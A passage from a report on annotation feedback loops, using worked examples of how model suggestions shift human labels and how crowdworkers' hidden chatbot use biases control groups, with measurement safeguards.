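| The next model learns the shifted labels | Inferred from how training works |
| The shift grows with every round | Inferred, and not inevitable |

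A model's overuse of a label doesn't inevitably grow from round to round, as another example devised for this report shows. Suppose independent annotators would label 10% of comments "safety", the first model labels 30% that way, and annotators copy the model 70% of the time. Their labels then contain 24% "safety". If each new model exactly reproduces the share in the previous round's labels, the next two rounds give 19.8% and 16.9%. The share gradually returns to 10% because the labels that annotators don't copy correct the model a little each round.

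The result changes if working with the model also changes how people read. Suppose the share of items that annotators would label "safety" without suggestions moves a tenth of the way toward the model's share in each round. The two shares then meet at 15%, and nothing brings them back to 10%. Annotators now apply "safety" equally often with or without suggestions, so comparing those two conditions would show no influence. Errors would keep growing only if something else happened, such as the model exaggerating patterns in its training data, or annotators copying it more each round because its labels seem to agree with theirs.

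Munir and colleagues also worry about loops without people, in which one model generates the data that trains or tests another. Such loops have no uncopied labels. In the example, if annotators copied every label, the share would stay at 30%.

A project can protect itself with fairly little effort by recording which labels people gave before seeing suggestions and by keeping a test set of independent labels that is never used for training. If a new model does well on the assisted labels but no better than its predecessor on the independent ones, it has probably learned its predecessor's labeling tendencies.

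### Annotators who use an LLM without saying so

All these safeguards depend on unassisted annotators working without a model, but crowdworkers can open a chatbot in another tab. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used LLMs to summarise texts.

To measure LLM use, Xu and Malkin ran their own survey about privacy and drones in July and August 2025. They flagged people who admitted using an LLM, who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions. They flagged 83.7% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk and 8% of 50 people on Prolific, another platform, but could not confirm who had used an LLM. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants came from closely related internet addresses, which suggests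 that some of them were working together.

These figures are for written answers, and LLM use for choosing labels could be quite different. Of the suspected LLM users, 67.4% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, although current chatbots answered it correctly. They may have used an LLM for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. Someone who asks a chatbot for a label can click the answer without pasting anything into the form, so the same checks could easily miss it.

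Researchers' own reports of LLM use cannot replace measurement. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed LLM use. The other 56 may have had workers who didn't use LLMs, or may have missed it. Of the 44, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign of LLM use, but Xu and Malkin's suspected users had a longer median time than other people (607 seconds compared with 372), though the difference was not significant. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

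Hidden LLM use in a control group usually makes convergence look smaller than it is. Suppose unaided annotators match a model's labels 40% of the time and assisted ones 80%. If 30% of the supposedly unaided group take their labels from a chatbot that matches the model 80% of the time, the group's agreement with the model is $0.7 \times 0.40 + 0.3 \times 0.80$, or 52%. The measured convergence is then 28 percentage points instead of 40. Schroeder and colleagues recruited their workers on Prolific. If any of the control group used an LLM, the true shift was probably larger than the one they measured.

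The same hidden copying would bias a human sample meant to correct a model. In the earlier example, independent annotators label 10% of comments "safety" and the model labels 30% that way. If annotators copied 8% of their labels from a chatbot, the estimate would rise by 1.6 percentage points, and if they copied 84%, it would rise by about 17. This assumes that the chatbot gives comments the same labels as the project's model, which is more likely if both are versions of the same LLM.

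Blocking copy and paste only partly prevents LLM use. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used an LLM, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. No participants used a browser agent, an AI system that operates web pages by itself, but such agents weren't yet widely available. An agent can read an item and click a label without copying any text, so a project that needs certainty could have a few annotators label some of the items under supervision. If the crowd agrees with the model much more often than the supervised annotators do on those items, some of the crowd may have used an LLM.
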